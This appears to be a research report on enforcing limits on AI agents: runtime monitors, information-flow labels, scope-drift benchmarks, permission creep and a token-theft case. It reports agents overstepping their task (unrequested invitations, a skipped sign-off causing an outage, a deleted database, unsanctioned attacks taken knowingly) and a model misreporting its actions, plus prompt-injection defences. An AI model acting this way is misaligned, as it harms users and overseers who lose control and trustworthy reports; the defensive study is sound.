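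Blocking a call does not always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, because an agent that receives a clear explanation can correct itself. Palumbo and colleagues also turned the written policies for simulated airline and retail customer service into rules. Averaged over three models, the task completion rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. The rules prevented mistakes that would have failed the task, such as cancelling a reservation that didn't qualify for cancellation.

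### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), as Palumbo and colleagues summarize it, describes which safety properties a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. A safety property is a rule that a program breaks at a definite step, such as "do not email a supplier after opening the salary file" or "do not buy more than one item". In each case, the monitor can refuse the step that would break the rule.

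A monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, such as a rule that an agent must eventually pay a supplier. However long the agent has left the supplier unpaid, it might still pay next, so there is no forbidden step to block. Blocking actions also cannot make the agent pay.

Rules that depend on the future are hard to enforce for a similar reason. Suppose an agent may cancel a hotel booking only if it then makes a new one. When the agent asks to cancel, the monitor cannot check whether a new booking will follow. The organisation can often solve this by requiring the agent to make the new booking first. Palumbo and colleagues do something similar with GitHub's coding assistant in the VS Code editor, where FORGE prevents the assistant from publishing code until security scans have covered every recent edit.

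A monitor cannot detect some disclosures from a single run. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to cancel the printing order if the team's pay exceeds $400,000. The assistant emails the printing firm only that the order is cancelled. If the firm knows about the condition, it learns something about the team's pay. To detect this, the monitor would have to compare the email with what the assistant would have sent if pay had been lower, but it has a record only of what happened.

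### Budgets that several agents share

A shared budget is a history-based check on amounts. In the purchasing example, the agents can still exceed a shared limit if both check the remaining allowance at the same moment, because each finds one item left and places an order. Zhou and Zhang address this by checking the allowance and reserving part of it in a single indivisible (atomic) step. The first agent's reservation then reduces the allowance to zero before the second agent can check it, so the second order fails.

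Retries are harder to handle. Suppose the first agent's order times out and nobody knows whether the shop processed it. If the agent orders again, the user may receive two items. If both attempts carry the same identifier, a shop that detects duplicates can ignore the second.

This is standard practice in distributed computing, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. It might switch to another shop or split the order, and the new request would not have the old identifier. Withdrawing the agent's permission would prevent another attempt but not cancel an order the shop has already received.

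The safest course is to keep the reservation until the shop confirms what happened. This may delay useful work, but releasing the reservation early risks a second purchase. How long to wait depends on which mistake would be worse, so a company might risk buying a second box of paper but not a second printing press.

Delegation needs a similar precaution. In Muruaga's system, an agent that hands over part of a task passes on both the limit and the amount already used, so the second agent cannot start again from zero. When an attacker tried three transfers against a limit of two, the system refused the third. This test shows that the count works, but neither Muruaga nor Zhou and Zhang measures how much legitimate work a held reservation delays.

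### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control tracks data instead of the sequence of calls. The system labels each piece of data with its source or sensitivity. Anything the agent derives from that data inherits the label, which the system checks before letting the data out or letting it influence an important action.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, does this by separating planning from handling data. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to email the printing firm the price in the agreed quote. A planning model writes a short program from her request alone. The program opens the quote, extracts the price and emails it to the firm. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value comes from.

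The file tool returns the text of the quote, and the interpreter records its source. When the next step extracts the figure $1,850, the interpreter attaches the same record to it. Before the assistant emails the price, the interpreter checks whether information from the quote may go to the printing firm. The company's policy allows it, so the assistant sends the email.

If the program had taken a figure from the salary file instead, the figure would carry that file's restriction and the interpreter would refuse to send the email. Writing the amount in words would make no difference, because the check depends on where the value came from. An instruction planted in the quote could not add a step, because the program was complete before the assistant opened the file, but it could still lead the assistant to extract the wrong price.

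This method suits tasks that a model can plan in advance. It is harder to use when the manager asks the assistant to "deal with whatever the printing firm wants", because the plan depends on an email nobody has opened yet. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises CaMeL's programming language, a restricted form of Python, because some features it inherits make firm guarantees about data flow difficult. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

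*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a system that tracks labels while the agent decides what to do step by step. Fides can therefore handle tasks where the plan develops along the way, but the labels tend to spread. Once the model has read the salary file, anything it writes might contain a salary, so the system has to treat it all as confidential. Fides reduces this problem by hiding some tool results from the planning model.

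The researchers conclude that this kind of tracking can enforce "explicit secrecy". It follows data that the agent copies or transforms, but is not guaranteed to catch what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice to act, which is how the cancelled printing order discloses information.

### The cost of labelling

Costa, Köpf and colleagues report only a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo, but Palumbo and colleagues found a much larger loss when they applied the Fides policy through FORGE. They ran GPT-4o on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 under attack, five times with each defence. In all the runs below, the agent also received repeated reminders of the user's original request.

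| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Removing tools the request does not need | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Fides policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The two findings on Fides could both be right. Palumbo and colleagues used its policy with AgentDojo's standard agent, which was not designed to hide results from itself. Much of the usefulness that Costa, Köpf and colleagues report may come from hiding those results. If so, an organisation that adds labels to an existing agent can expect to lose more usefulness than one that designs the agent around them.

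The Fides policy blocks important actions once untrusted content has entered the conversation. Palumbo and colleagues' provenance policy instead checks whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source, so a payment to a supplier the user named can go ahead even after the agent has read a stranger's email. This nearly doubled the number of ordinary tasks completed, with about the same protection.

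Even so, simply removing unneeded tools may be the better choice when attacks are uncommon. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve an attack. Going by the table, the tool filter would let about three attacks succeed and the provenance policy about one. But the provenance policy would also leave roughly

9,900 × (73.4% − 62.5%) ≈ 1,080

more ordinary tasks unfinished, or about 500 for each attack it prevents. That could be reasonable for an agent that handles large payments but hardly for one that books meeting rooms. The balance may also shift with newer models, which might find more ways to finish a task after a refusal.

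### Whether the labels can be accurate enough

Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee that FORGE will enforce a policy holds only if FORGE sees every relevant action and receives accurate facts. A company that gives its whole shared drive one label meets neither condition well, because the label will be too strict for the lunch menu or too loose for the salary file. Labelling each file separately is more accurate but takes work, and an ordinary project file may still contain a comment about someone's pay.

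A single call can also trigger a chain of actions. Goel describes agents that start automated pipelines for testing and releasing software. The pipeline may have access to passwords and production systems that the agent lacks. Its steps run outside the agent's tools, so a monitor that receives only the call to start the pipeline cannot label them individually. In Goel's small experiment with GPT-5.1, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten unprotected runs of a scenario in which a pipeline script sent secrets out.

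Labels can also miss information that becomes sensitive only in combination. When an agent combines two documents, the result normally takes the stricter of their labels. In Anthropic's salary example, the agent works out pay from a budget and some offer letters. If neither source is labelled as pay data, the inferred salary won't be either. A history-based rule could restrict the agent after it has opened both, but someone would first have to realise what they reveal together.

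A system that labels data accurately still needs a way to decide when to make exceptions. Suppose a quote is labelled internal, but a printing firm needs to know the price in it. Security researchers call permission to release restricted data "declassification" and permission for less trusted data to influence a protected decision "endorsement". A policy can grant both in advance for routine cases. In other cases, a person or a model has to judge whether the user would want the exception.

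Whether precise authorization can prevent harmful combinations depends largely on how often legitimate work requires sending internal information outside the company. If payroll data must never go to a supplier, the company can label one folder, check the few routes by which data can leave, and block transfers without asking anyone. Correspondence with a printing firm is harder to control because almost every useful reply draws on internal information. The company could ask a manager to approve each release. But if she responds like the testers who accepted most of the dangerous commands they saw, she would approve many of the wrong releases.

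## Whether agents stay within the task they were given

Labels can keep a salary figure inside the company, but they don't stop the office assistant from opening the salary file during a task unrelated to pay. The assistant might open the file, contact people the manager never mentioned, or change records the manager never mentioned, because doing so seems useful. This in-task drift can happen without an attacker.

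Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 reported incidents involving deployed agents. One of their 12 failure types is "boundary violation", in which an agent reaches or acts beyond what its users understood they had delegated. They also describe a 2025 case in which Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug. It was running with an engineer's elevated permissions and skipped the two-person sign-off required for changes to live systems. As a result, an AWS service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Whether this counts as residual risk depends on whether the sign-off was a technical control or a rule that engineers were expected to follow.

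Incident reports can't show how often agents go beyond the task they were given, because they leave out the cases nobody noticed. Researchers therefore give agents simulated tasks with a chance to overreach and count how often they do.

### The Authorization Drift Benchmark

The largest such test of drift across different kinds of work comes from Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. Their Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 simulated tasks in seven areas, including office work, finance and cloud computing. Each task has a compliant path, which is a series of calls that completes it within bounds, and several tempting shortcuts or extras that go out of bounds. The researchers write the boundary as

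B = (D, T, S, H),

where D is the data the agent may access, T the tools it may use, S the scope of the task, and H how long the agent may keep working or keep information. Each part of the boundary has its own type of drift.

| Type of drift | What the agent does | When it is most common in a run | Share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Reads information the task doesn't need | Early to middle | 45.2% |
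| Tool | Uses a tool beyond its permitted purpose | Near the end | 14.3% |
| Scope | Affects people or records outside the request | Second half | 12.8% |
| Time | Saves information or schedules follow-ups for a one-off task | Second half | 15.3% |

In one task, a user named Priya asks an agent to set up a poll on Meetlark, a scheduling service. The agent should give her the link, close the poll once four people have voted, and tell her the winning time. This takes only three tool calls. The agent has ten tools, and the researchers count six as out of bounds for this task. The service's replies contain hints that make those six look useful, such as a field recommending a calendar invitation.

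In its first run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task but also opened the voters' profiles, sent calendar invitations in Priya's name and saved a summary to memory. In its final message, it listed the invitations and the saved summary as finished work and offered to post to Slack. Of 40 runs across ten models, 19 included at least one such action.

The full evaluation covers 13 models and 25,207 runs. Its drift rate is the share of runs with at least one out-of-bounds call, so a run with six such calls counts the same as a run with one. The compliant success rate is the share of runs that complete the task without drift. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92.3% of runs and drifted in 57.1%, and its compliant success rate was 39.9%.

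| | Stayed within bounds | Drifted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 399 | 524 | 923 |
| Did not complete it | 30 | 47 | 77 |
| Total | 429 | 571 | 1,000 |

A company that checked only task completion would accept 923 of these runs, although the model went out of bounds in more than half of them. The extra access brought no visible benefit, since the model completed the task in about 93% of the runs where it stayed within bounds and 92% of those where it did not.

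Six models completed at least 90% of their runs, and they drifted in 43% to 61% of them. Two Qwen models were at opposite ends of that range even though each completed about 92% of its runs, so completion rate alone doesn't determine how often a model drifts. An agent that does little has few opportunities to drift, and Llama 4 Maverick, which had the lowest drift rate at 3%, completed only 27% of its runs.

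Drift also tends to recur on the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted at least once in four attempts on 66.2% of tasks, and on those tasks it drifted in about 86% of attempts. A team that repeats a task a few times therefore has a good chance of finding drift, but in five runs it would probably miss a mistake that happens once in a thousand.

Cao and colleagues also tried the common arrangement in which a model writes a plan and then carries it out. For Qwen3.6-35B, this cut the drift rate from 0.61 to 0.08, but the completion rate fell from 92.5% to 24.4%. A simpler method, having the model reason before each action, worked better for Qwen3.6-35B, raising its compliant success rate from 37% to about 46%, but the rate fell for the other three models tested.

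### Temptation, labels and trial runs

The benchmark measures what agents do when a temptation is present, and Cao and colleagues say it does not estimate how often agents drift in ordinary use. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted only on tasks with a temptation like those in the benchmark, its overall rate would depend on how common such tasks are, which nobody knows. It would drift in about 3% of office tasks if one in 20 had such a temptation, and in about 29% if half did.

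The researchers also selected for drift when they built the tasks. Their automatic check accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs went out of bounds. When a task failed, a model revised it, with instructions to strengthen any hint that agents had ignored. People reviewed tasks that still failed after three rounds. Of the 648 tasks, 568 were revised at least once. Qwen3.6-35B, one of the two models used in the trial runs, had the highest drift rate, perhaps partly because the researchers had tuned the temptations to it.

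Some of the boundaries are debatable. Priya asked for the follow-up to feel appropriate to how well the team know each other, and the scheduling service recommended a calendar invitation. Some users would want the invitations sent. Other cases are clearer, such as an agent that searches a manager's mailbox when it only has to draft a follow-up email from a contact record it already has. Both kinds count equally toward the drift rate, and a language model set the boundary in each task.

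A person audited 20 randomly chosen tasks and found the requests natural and the temptations well made in all of them. The compliant path and the rules for judging success each passed the audit in only 14 tasks. Because the sample was small, the true pass rate for each could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Only 12 tasks passed on every point.

A flawed compliant path would matter most if agents could finish the task only by going out of bounds. The runs suggest that this is uncommon. On 86.18% of the 644 tasks analysed, at least one run was clean, meaning that it completed the task without drifting. That doesn't mean agents usually do so, because each task had up to 32 attempts by eight models and one clean run was enough. On average, 33.7% of a task's runs were clean. Agents completed another 35 tasks (5.4%) only in runs that drifted, and never completed the remaining 54.

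None of the 13 models is among the strongest now deployed, so the rates may not apply to newer systems. The benchmark detects drift by comparing each call with a list of forbidden calls written for that task, so it misses any overreach the list's author did not think of.

The same list could be used to prevent drift as well as detect it. If a monitor had blocked every listed call and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had otherwise carried on as before, its compliant success rate could have risen from 39.9% to as much as 92.3%, because the judge ignored the drifting calls when deciding whether a run had succeeded. In practice, some agents would fail the task after being blocked. The larger obstacle is that a deployed agent has no such list, so someone has to decide what is out of bounds while the task is running, based on little more than the user's request.

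### Stating the limits in the request

The easiest way to set an agent's limits is to state them in the request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark of coding tasks that involve no attacker and that an agent can complete without overstepping. It argues that tests should not state the authorized scope, because the agent then only has to recognise the stated limits rather than work them out itself.

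*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports about 7,500 runs across the benchmark's 500 scenarios. Removing the statement of scope raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. According to the survey, this suggests that the agent matches its actions to a stated limit rather than inferring one from the task. The result is partly good news for a company using the agent, because a sentence or two about scope prevented all the overreach that the test measured. The survey also reports much lower rates for OpenHands, which asks before continuing, than for products that let the agent proceed.

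However, users rarely write such sentences, and without them overreach is easy to provoke. *SNARE* (2026) ran 10,000 tests on combinations of coding agents and models, using a system that adapts its scenarios to draw out overeager behaviour. About one benign task in five (19.51%) led to an unauthorized action. In one data-migration task, all four combinations shown leaked production credentials. Like the 57.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, these rates depend on how hard the researchers tried to produce the behaviour.

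A sentence in the request is also only an instruction. Replit's agent deleted the database after its user had told it to change nothing.

### Passing authority from one step to the next

*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes RAC, a system that enforces the task boundary outside the model, in the program that forwards tool calls to outside services. Another trusted part of the company's software must first provide an authorization grant. RAC then blocks any call that the grant and the steps accepted so far do not support.

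In the paper's main example, Alice wants an assistant to find free slots for a meeting. The assistant has standing access to her calendar, email and internal messages, but the grant for this task only lets it read her calendar and work out when she is free, and forbids it from contacting anyone. The assistant reads the calendar, then searches her email for background on the meeting, infers a conflict, and sends a message to reschedule. Ordinary permission checks would allow all of these calls.

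RAC allows the first call because the grant covers the action, the calendar and the purpose. It takes these facts from Alice's session, the tool's registered description and the checked arguments of the call, and gives no weight to the model's own account of what it is doing. After the call, RAC records the result, the step that produced it and the authority that remains. For data, actions and purposes, the rule is

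authority after a step = authority before it ∩ what the step's result may support.

Suppose the assistant was allowed to read the calendar and work out free times before the call, and the company has specified that a calendar result may be used only to work out free times. In the next step, the assistant may then do only that. Its authority can shrink as the work goes on but can't grow without a new grant.

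When the assistant proposes the email search, RAC checks whether anything justifies it. A calendar entry may mention an email thread, but that does not authorize the assistant to open the thread, so RAC blocks the search. RAC also leaves the blocked search out of the record of accepted steps, which prevents the assistant from using it to justify the message.

The researchers tested RAC on TraceBench, a set of 1,248 workflows of which 1,008 should be blocked. They then had a language model write 300 more plans without telling it about RAC or the types of drift they were looking for. In the second test, the number of violations differed slightly between systems, because blocking one step changes which later steps the agent reaches.

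| Check | TraceBench violations missed, out of 1,008 | Violations blocked in the model-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 789 | 80 of 237 (33.8%) |
| Record of resources already used | 624 | 163 of 243 (67.1%) |
| Both combined | 509 | 163 of 237 (68.8%) |
| RAC | 0 | 207 of 223 (92.8%) |

The perfect score on TraceBench is weak evidence, because the researchers derived the right answers from the same rules that RAC enforces. It confirms that the software works as designed. The model-written plans are a fairer test. No system blocked a permitted step in them, and most of RAC's 16 misses involved earlier notes or results whose reliability was unclear from the records. But Zhang and colleagues counted only decisions that followed from plain facts about a call, and left out those that depended on interpreting text, as many of the harder questions about scope do.

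RAC also worked with a real MCP file server. In one workflow, the agent had a grant to read and summarise a project file, but it then proposed writing the content to a shared outgoing folder. The file system would have allowed this, but RAC blocked the call before it reached the server. Over 29 planned steps, RAC blocked nine calls and prevented all five unsafe file operations that went through without it.

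It is less clear how much the chain of authority adds to a well-written task policy. In Alice's case, Progent-style rules that did not permit email would block the search without needing a record of earlier steps. The researchers compared RAC with simpler filters but not with Progent.

The current version of RAC would also interfere with common work, because it requires each step to draw on only one earlier step. The manager told the office assistant to pay an invoice if it matched the quote. A payment based on both documents would have two sources, so RAC would block it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAC can reject harmless combinations like this, and say that allowing them would require a rule for merging authority.

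RAC's central assumption is that the grant already matches what the user wants. In Priya's case, someone would have to decide whether a request for an appropriate follow-up covers reading the voters' profiles, and RAC would enforce either answer equally well. It therefore keeps an agent within a boundary over many steps, but doesn't determine where that boundary should be, which the benchmark had already settled with its list of forbidden calls.

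### Limits on accumulated risk

Past behaviour can supply some of an agent's limits when the request doesn't state them. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) combines limits taken from the user's words with limits learned from earlier runs of similar tasks. A language model extracts explicit limits, such as a named recipient or a maximum total payment, then assigns the task to a category. Past runs in that category provide a list of tools normally used and thresholds for three quantities: all tool calls, calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, 95% of past runs fall within each threshold.

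A call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool outside the list fails at once. If a call would exceed a threshold, RATION holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by 50%.

Suppose 95% of the office assistant's past bill-paying runs made three or fewer calls that changed something. In today's run, the assistant has made three and now proposes a fourth, to renew the document-signing subscription. RATION holds the call and raises the threshold to 4.5. If the assistant proposes the renewal again, the call is within the new threshold and goes ahead, unless an explicit limit on payees or spending forbids it. The hold gives the agent a reason to reconsider but doesn't by itself prevent the renewal. If the renewal had been the second such call, it would not have triggered the threshold.

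Most of Du and colleagues' tests concern prompt injection. They used GPT-5.4 on DTap, a benchmark covering 14 kinds of work, and GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without and with RATION | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with RATION |
|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
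| Agent Security Bench | 46.8% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

These drawbacks are small compared with those of most other defences in the study. The learned thresholds explain only part of the improvement. On AgentDyn, explicit limits on single calls and on totals reduced the rate of successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of usual tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%. In the telecoms part of DTap, adding the thresholds did not reduce successful attacks further.

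One smaller experiment had no attacker. A web address returned an ordinary "not found" error, and the agent could respond by probing addresses the user had not asked about. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs. This fell to 58.3% with Progent, 25.0% with the best of the other systems and zero with RATION, which still completed every task that involved no error. In a second scenario, the server refused requests because it had received too many, and the agent did something unsafe in 11.1% of runs without a defence and in none with RATION. The samples were probably small, because the percentages are all multiples of one-twelfth in the first scenario and one-eighteenth in the second.

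This approach is better suited to drift that shows up as unusual activity, such as an agent that keeps trying new addresses after an error, than to drift that has become normal. If agents regularly read more than they need, their past runs will include the extra reading, and the threshold will allow for it. Data drift was the most common kind for nearly all the models that Cao and colleagues tested, so a company would need to check its old runs for overreach before using them to set the threshold.

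### Frontier models and authorized scope in 2026

Developers of the most capable models have begun to test for overreach before release, with conflicting results. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. In OpenAI's tests of its own models, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

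The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite trend in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that the real target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on a smaller set.

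In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued after AISI told it that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorized environment. Sometimes it concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. An explicit statement of scope had kept Claude Code within bounds in a coding benchmark, but it did not always do so for GPT-6 Astra.

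AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The exercises are also very different from office work. Even so, the two evaluations rank GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders, so a good score on one scope test does not prove that a model will respect limits elsewhere.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is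 complete, but it could also carry on without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope.

The difficulty makes sense if a model learns to treat anything that keeps it from finishing a task as an obstacle to get around. A good agent should work around a broken web page but stop at a required sign-off, even though both hold up the work.

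Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes did not accurately report what it had and had not done. This makes drift harder to correct, because a user who receives an incomplete report may not know there is anything to undo. Priya could cancel the calendar invitations because Claude had told her about them.

In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The article gives no results on how well the new model stays within scope. The release suggests that OpenAI is now satisfied with the model, but it isn't independent evidence that the problem is solved.

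### Training or enforcement

The argument for training is that it can teach agents the limits that nobody writes down. A grant can name the printing firm and the amount, but it is unlikely to say that an assistant drafting a routine email should leave a manager's mailbox alone. A well-trained agent would know this, as a sensible employee would. Cao and colleagues' results also suggest that capable agents need not overreach, since equally capable models drifted at very different rates. Their comparison does not show that training caused the difference, because the models also differ in size and design.

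The case for enforcement is strongest where the company can state the limit. In some of AISI's test runs, the model recognised the boundary and crossed it, so a clearer instruction might not have helped. A blocked call fails regardless of the model's reasoning. An enforced limit also still applies when the model changes, which matters because GPT-6.1 Astra became worse at staying within scope even as it improved in other ways. OpenAI both held back a model whose behaviour it did not trust and cut off internet access when it resumed training.

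A company that deploys agents can select a model and write instructions, but unlike the developer, it usually can't retrain the model, and its supplier may replace the model within months. Enforcement is therefore the more dependable option for payments, outside messages and sensitive files, where the limits are fairly easy to state. When an agent is permitted to read a broad set of documents, the company still depends heavily on the developer's training to keep it from reading those it doesn't need.

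How much enforcement could achieve depends on how much of the boundary people can write down before the work starts. A direct test would give people only the user's request for each of the benchmark's 648 tasks and ask them to write a grant. Researchers could then count how many of the listed violations those grants block and how many compliant paths they leave open. If the grants blocked most violations and still let most tasks succeed, a system like RAC could prevent much of the drift that Cao and colleagues observed. If the grants often left out data the agent needed, or allowed extras because the request was vague, better enforcement would achieve little unless the model itself stayed within the task.

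## How permissions change after they are approved

People approve an agent's permissions based on how they understand its job at the time. The office assistant started with access to a calendar. Someone later added the payment tool, the supplier of the file tool released an update, and the company switched to a newer model. Each change may have been sensible, but nobody reviewed their combined effect. This is standing drift, and it can build up even if the agent keeps to its task on every run.

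| What changes | Example | Does the list of permissions change? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a permission and nobody removes it | The payment tool, added for one quarter-end | Yes |
| The system reuses an old "allow" decision | A program checks access at start-up and stores the answer | No |
| A credential stays valid after the work ends | A token for a ten-day task lasts 90 days | No |
| A supplier changes a tool | A read-only file connector gains a sharing action | Only if the new action needs a new permission |
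| People give the agent new kinds of work | Access approved for meeting notes now serves pay reviews | No |
| A more capable model replaces the old one | The new model infers salaries that the old one missed | No |

A reviewer who compares this month's list of permissions with last month's will reliably find only the first of these changes.

### Permissions nobody removes

Agents tend to accumulate permissions. People ask for a missing permission when their work stops without it, but an extra one usually causes no immediate problem, and removing it brings no visible benefit and might break something. Spending limits can loosen in the same way, for instance if a company raises an agent's daily cap for one busy week and forgets to lower it.

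Suppose an agent starts with 12 permissions, gains two at the end of each month and loses none. After a year it holds

12 + (2 × 12) = 36.

If an agent's permissions grow from 12 to 36, the number of ordered pairs of permissions grows from 132 to 1,260. If the agent has used 14 of the 36 in the last 90 days, the other 22 are idle.

Suppose that any permission expires after 90 days without use. The six permissions from the last three months are too new to expire. If the agent uses all six, they are already among the 14 active permissions, so 14 remain. If it uses none of them, 20 remain. The rule therefore removes between 16 and 22 permissions and keeps idle ones from accumulating.

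Automatic expiry would also remove some permissions that the agent needs. A permission to file the annual tax return would expire each spring, and someone would have to request it again the next year. That is a small nuisance for planned work, but it could be serious if the agent had to restore a backup in an emergency.

The more important weakness is that an agent may use a permission it doesn't need. If an agent opens the salary folder during an unrelated task, that access resets the 90-day clock and the agent keeps the permission. The rule would also never remove the calendar permission through which the assistant leaked the rival quotes, because the assistant uses it every day.

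A count of permissions also does not show how much access each one gives. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Each could appear in the ledger as a single permission in regular use.

Statistics on this subject mostly cover machine credentials in general. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, reports that 51% of organisations have no formal process for revoking long-lived secrets. The article also says that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed, a figure it attributes to OWASP, a software security foundation. Kolhe works on agent security at Okta, which sells identity management. Neither figure separates agents from other software, so together they make it plausible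 that agents hold many unused permissions but do not show how many.

### Stored decisions and lingering credentials

Software often stores the result of a permission check to save time. If a system keeps each result for 24 hours and the company withdraws a permission one hour after the last check, the agent can keep using that permission for another 23 hours. In the customer-support scenario from the six cyber agencies, an attacker exploits a stored result of this kind.

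The agencies recommend that a central policy service decide each request as it arrives. This makes every agent depend on that service, and each check takes time. A company could reasonably reuse decisions about access to the lunch menu for a few minutes but check every payment request as it arrives.

Stored data causes a similar problem, because restricting or deleting the original can leave copies accessible. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft Copilot kept returning cached content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The content included keys and access tokens.

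A credential can also stay valid after its purpose has ended. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, warns that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. Kolhe gives the example of an agent whose task ends on day 10. The employee behind the task leaves on day 30, and the agent reads customer data on day 45. If the token lasts 90 days, the agent passes every check on day 45, 35 days after its task ended. Kolhe uses the term "authorization drift" only for this gap between when access should end and when it does.

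### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Kolhe's main evidence is a 2025 attack on customers of Salesloft, a sales software company. Salesloft's product Drift (the name is unrelated to authorization drift) is an AI chat agent for company websites. Customers connected Drift to services such as Salesforce, where they keep sales records, and Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for those connections.

Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott. Google's investigators wrote that from 8 August to at least 18 August the intruders "targeted Salesforce customer instances through compromised OAuth tokens" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.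 The security company Wiz reports that on 9 August the intruders also used stolen tokens to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

On 20 August, Salesloft announced a security issue and cut the connections between Drift and Salesforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice asked customers to reconnect the two products but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens. Google made the thefts public on 26 August and said the attackers had not exploited any flaw in Salesforce's platform.

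Outsiders carried out this attack with stolen credentials, and no agent misjudged anything, so it falls outside residual risk as defined here. It is relevant because the tokens represented live grants that customers had approved for a chat agent, and Salesforce had no reason to refuse them.

Kolhe calls the case a textbook example of authorization drift and describes the tokens as forgotten, with no remaining business need. The other accounts only partly support this. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift, which suggests that many were still using it. A rule that cancels idle permissions would not have revoked those customers' tokens.

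Shorter lifetimes might not have helped much either. The Hacker News reports that the intruders also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens when old ones expire. Narrower tokens would have limited what the intruders could read, however long the tokens lasted, so the case is better evidence for narrow grants than for expiry dates.

### Tools that change after approval

A company that approves a tool usually approves what the tool does at the time. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour later, and the agent has no way to tell. The tool could start returning manipulated results or copying conversations to a third party. Users can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it at a known version, so unexpected changes are much less likely.

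A tool can change after approval without anyone acting maliciously. OpenAI describes a read-only connector that gains the ability to change records, or to send them somewhere new, through an update. OpenAI advises companies to block new actions until the person responsible for the tool has reviewed them.

Suppose the assistant's file connector can search for and open files, and an update lets it create public links to them. If the company's token allows only reading, the file service will refuse to create a link. But the company may have issued a token with full access, since the connector could only read files at the time. The extra access was harmless while no tool could use it, but the update lets the connector use it without any change to the token.

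Signed, versioned tool definitions make such changes easier to detect. A definition states a tool's name, its arguments and the permissions it needs. In ETDI, a 2025 proposal that Zhou and Zhang describe, the supplier signs each version of the definition with a cryptographic key. The agent's software can then check that the definition came from the supplier and that nobody has altered it. If the software also records which version the company approved, it can block the connector when a new version arrives and ask the company to decide again.

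This works for the public link if the supplier adds the action to the definition. It would not detect a supplier who changes the program on its server but not the definition, because the signature covers only the text of the definition.

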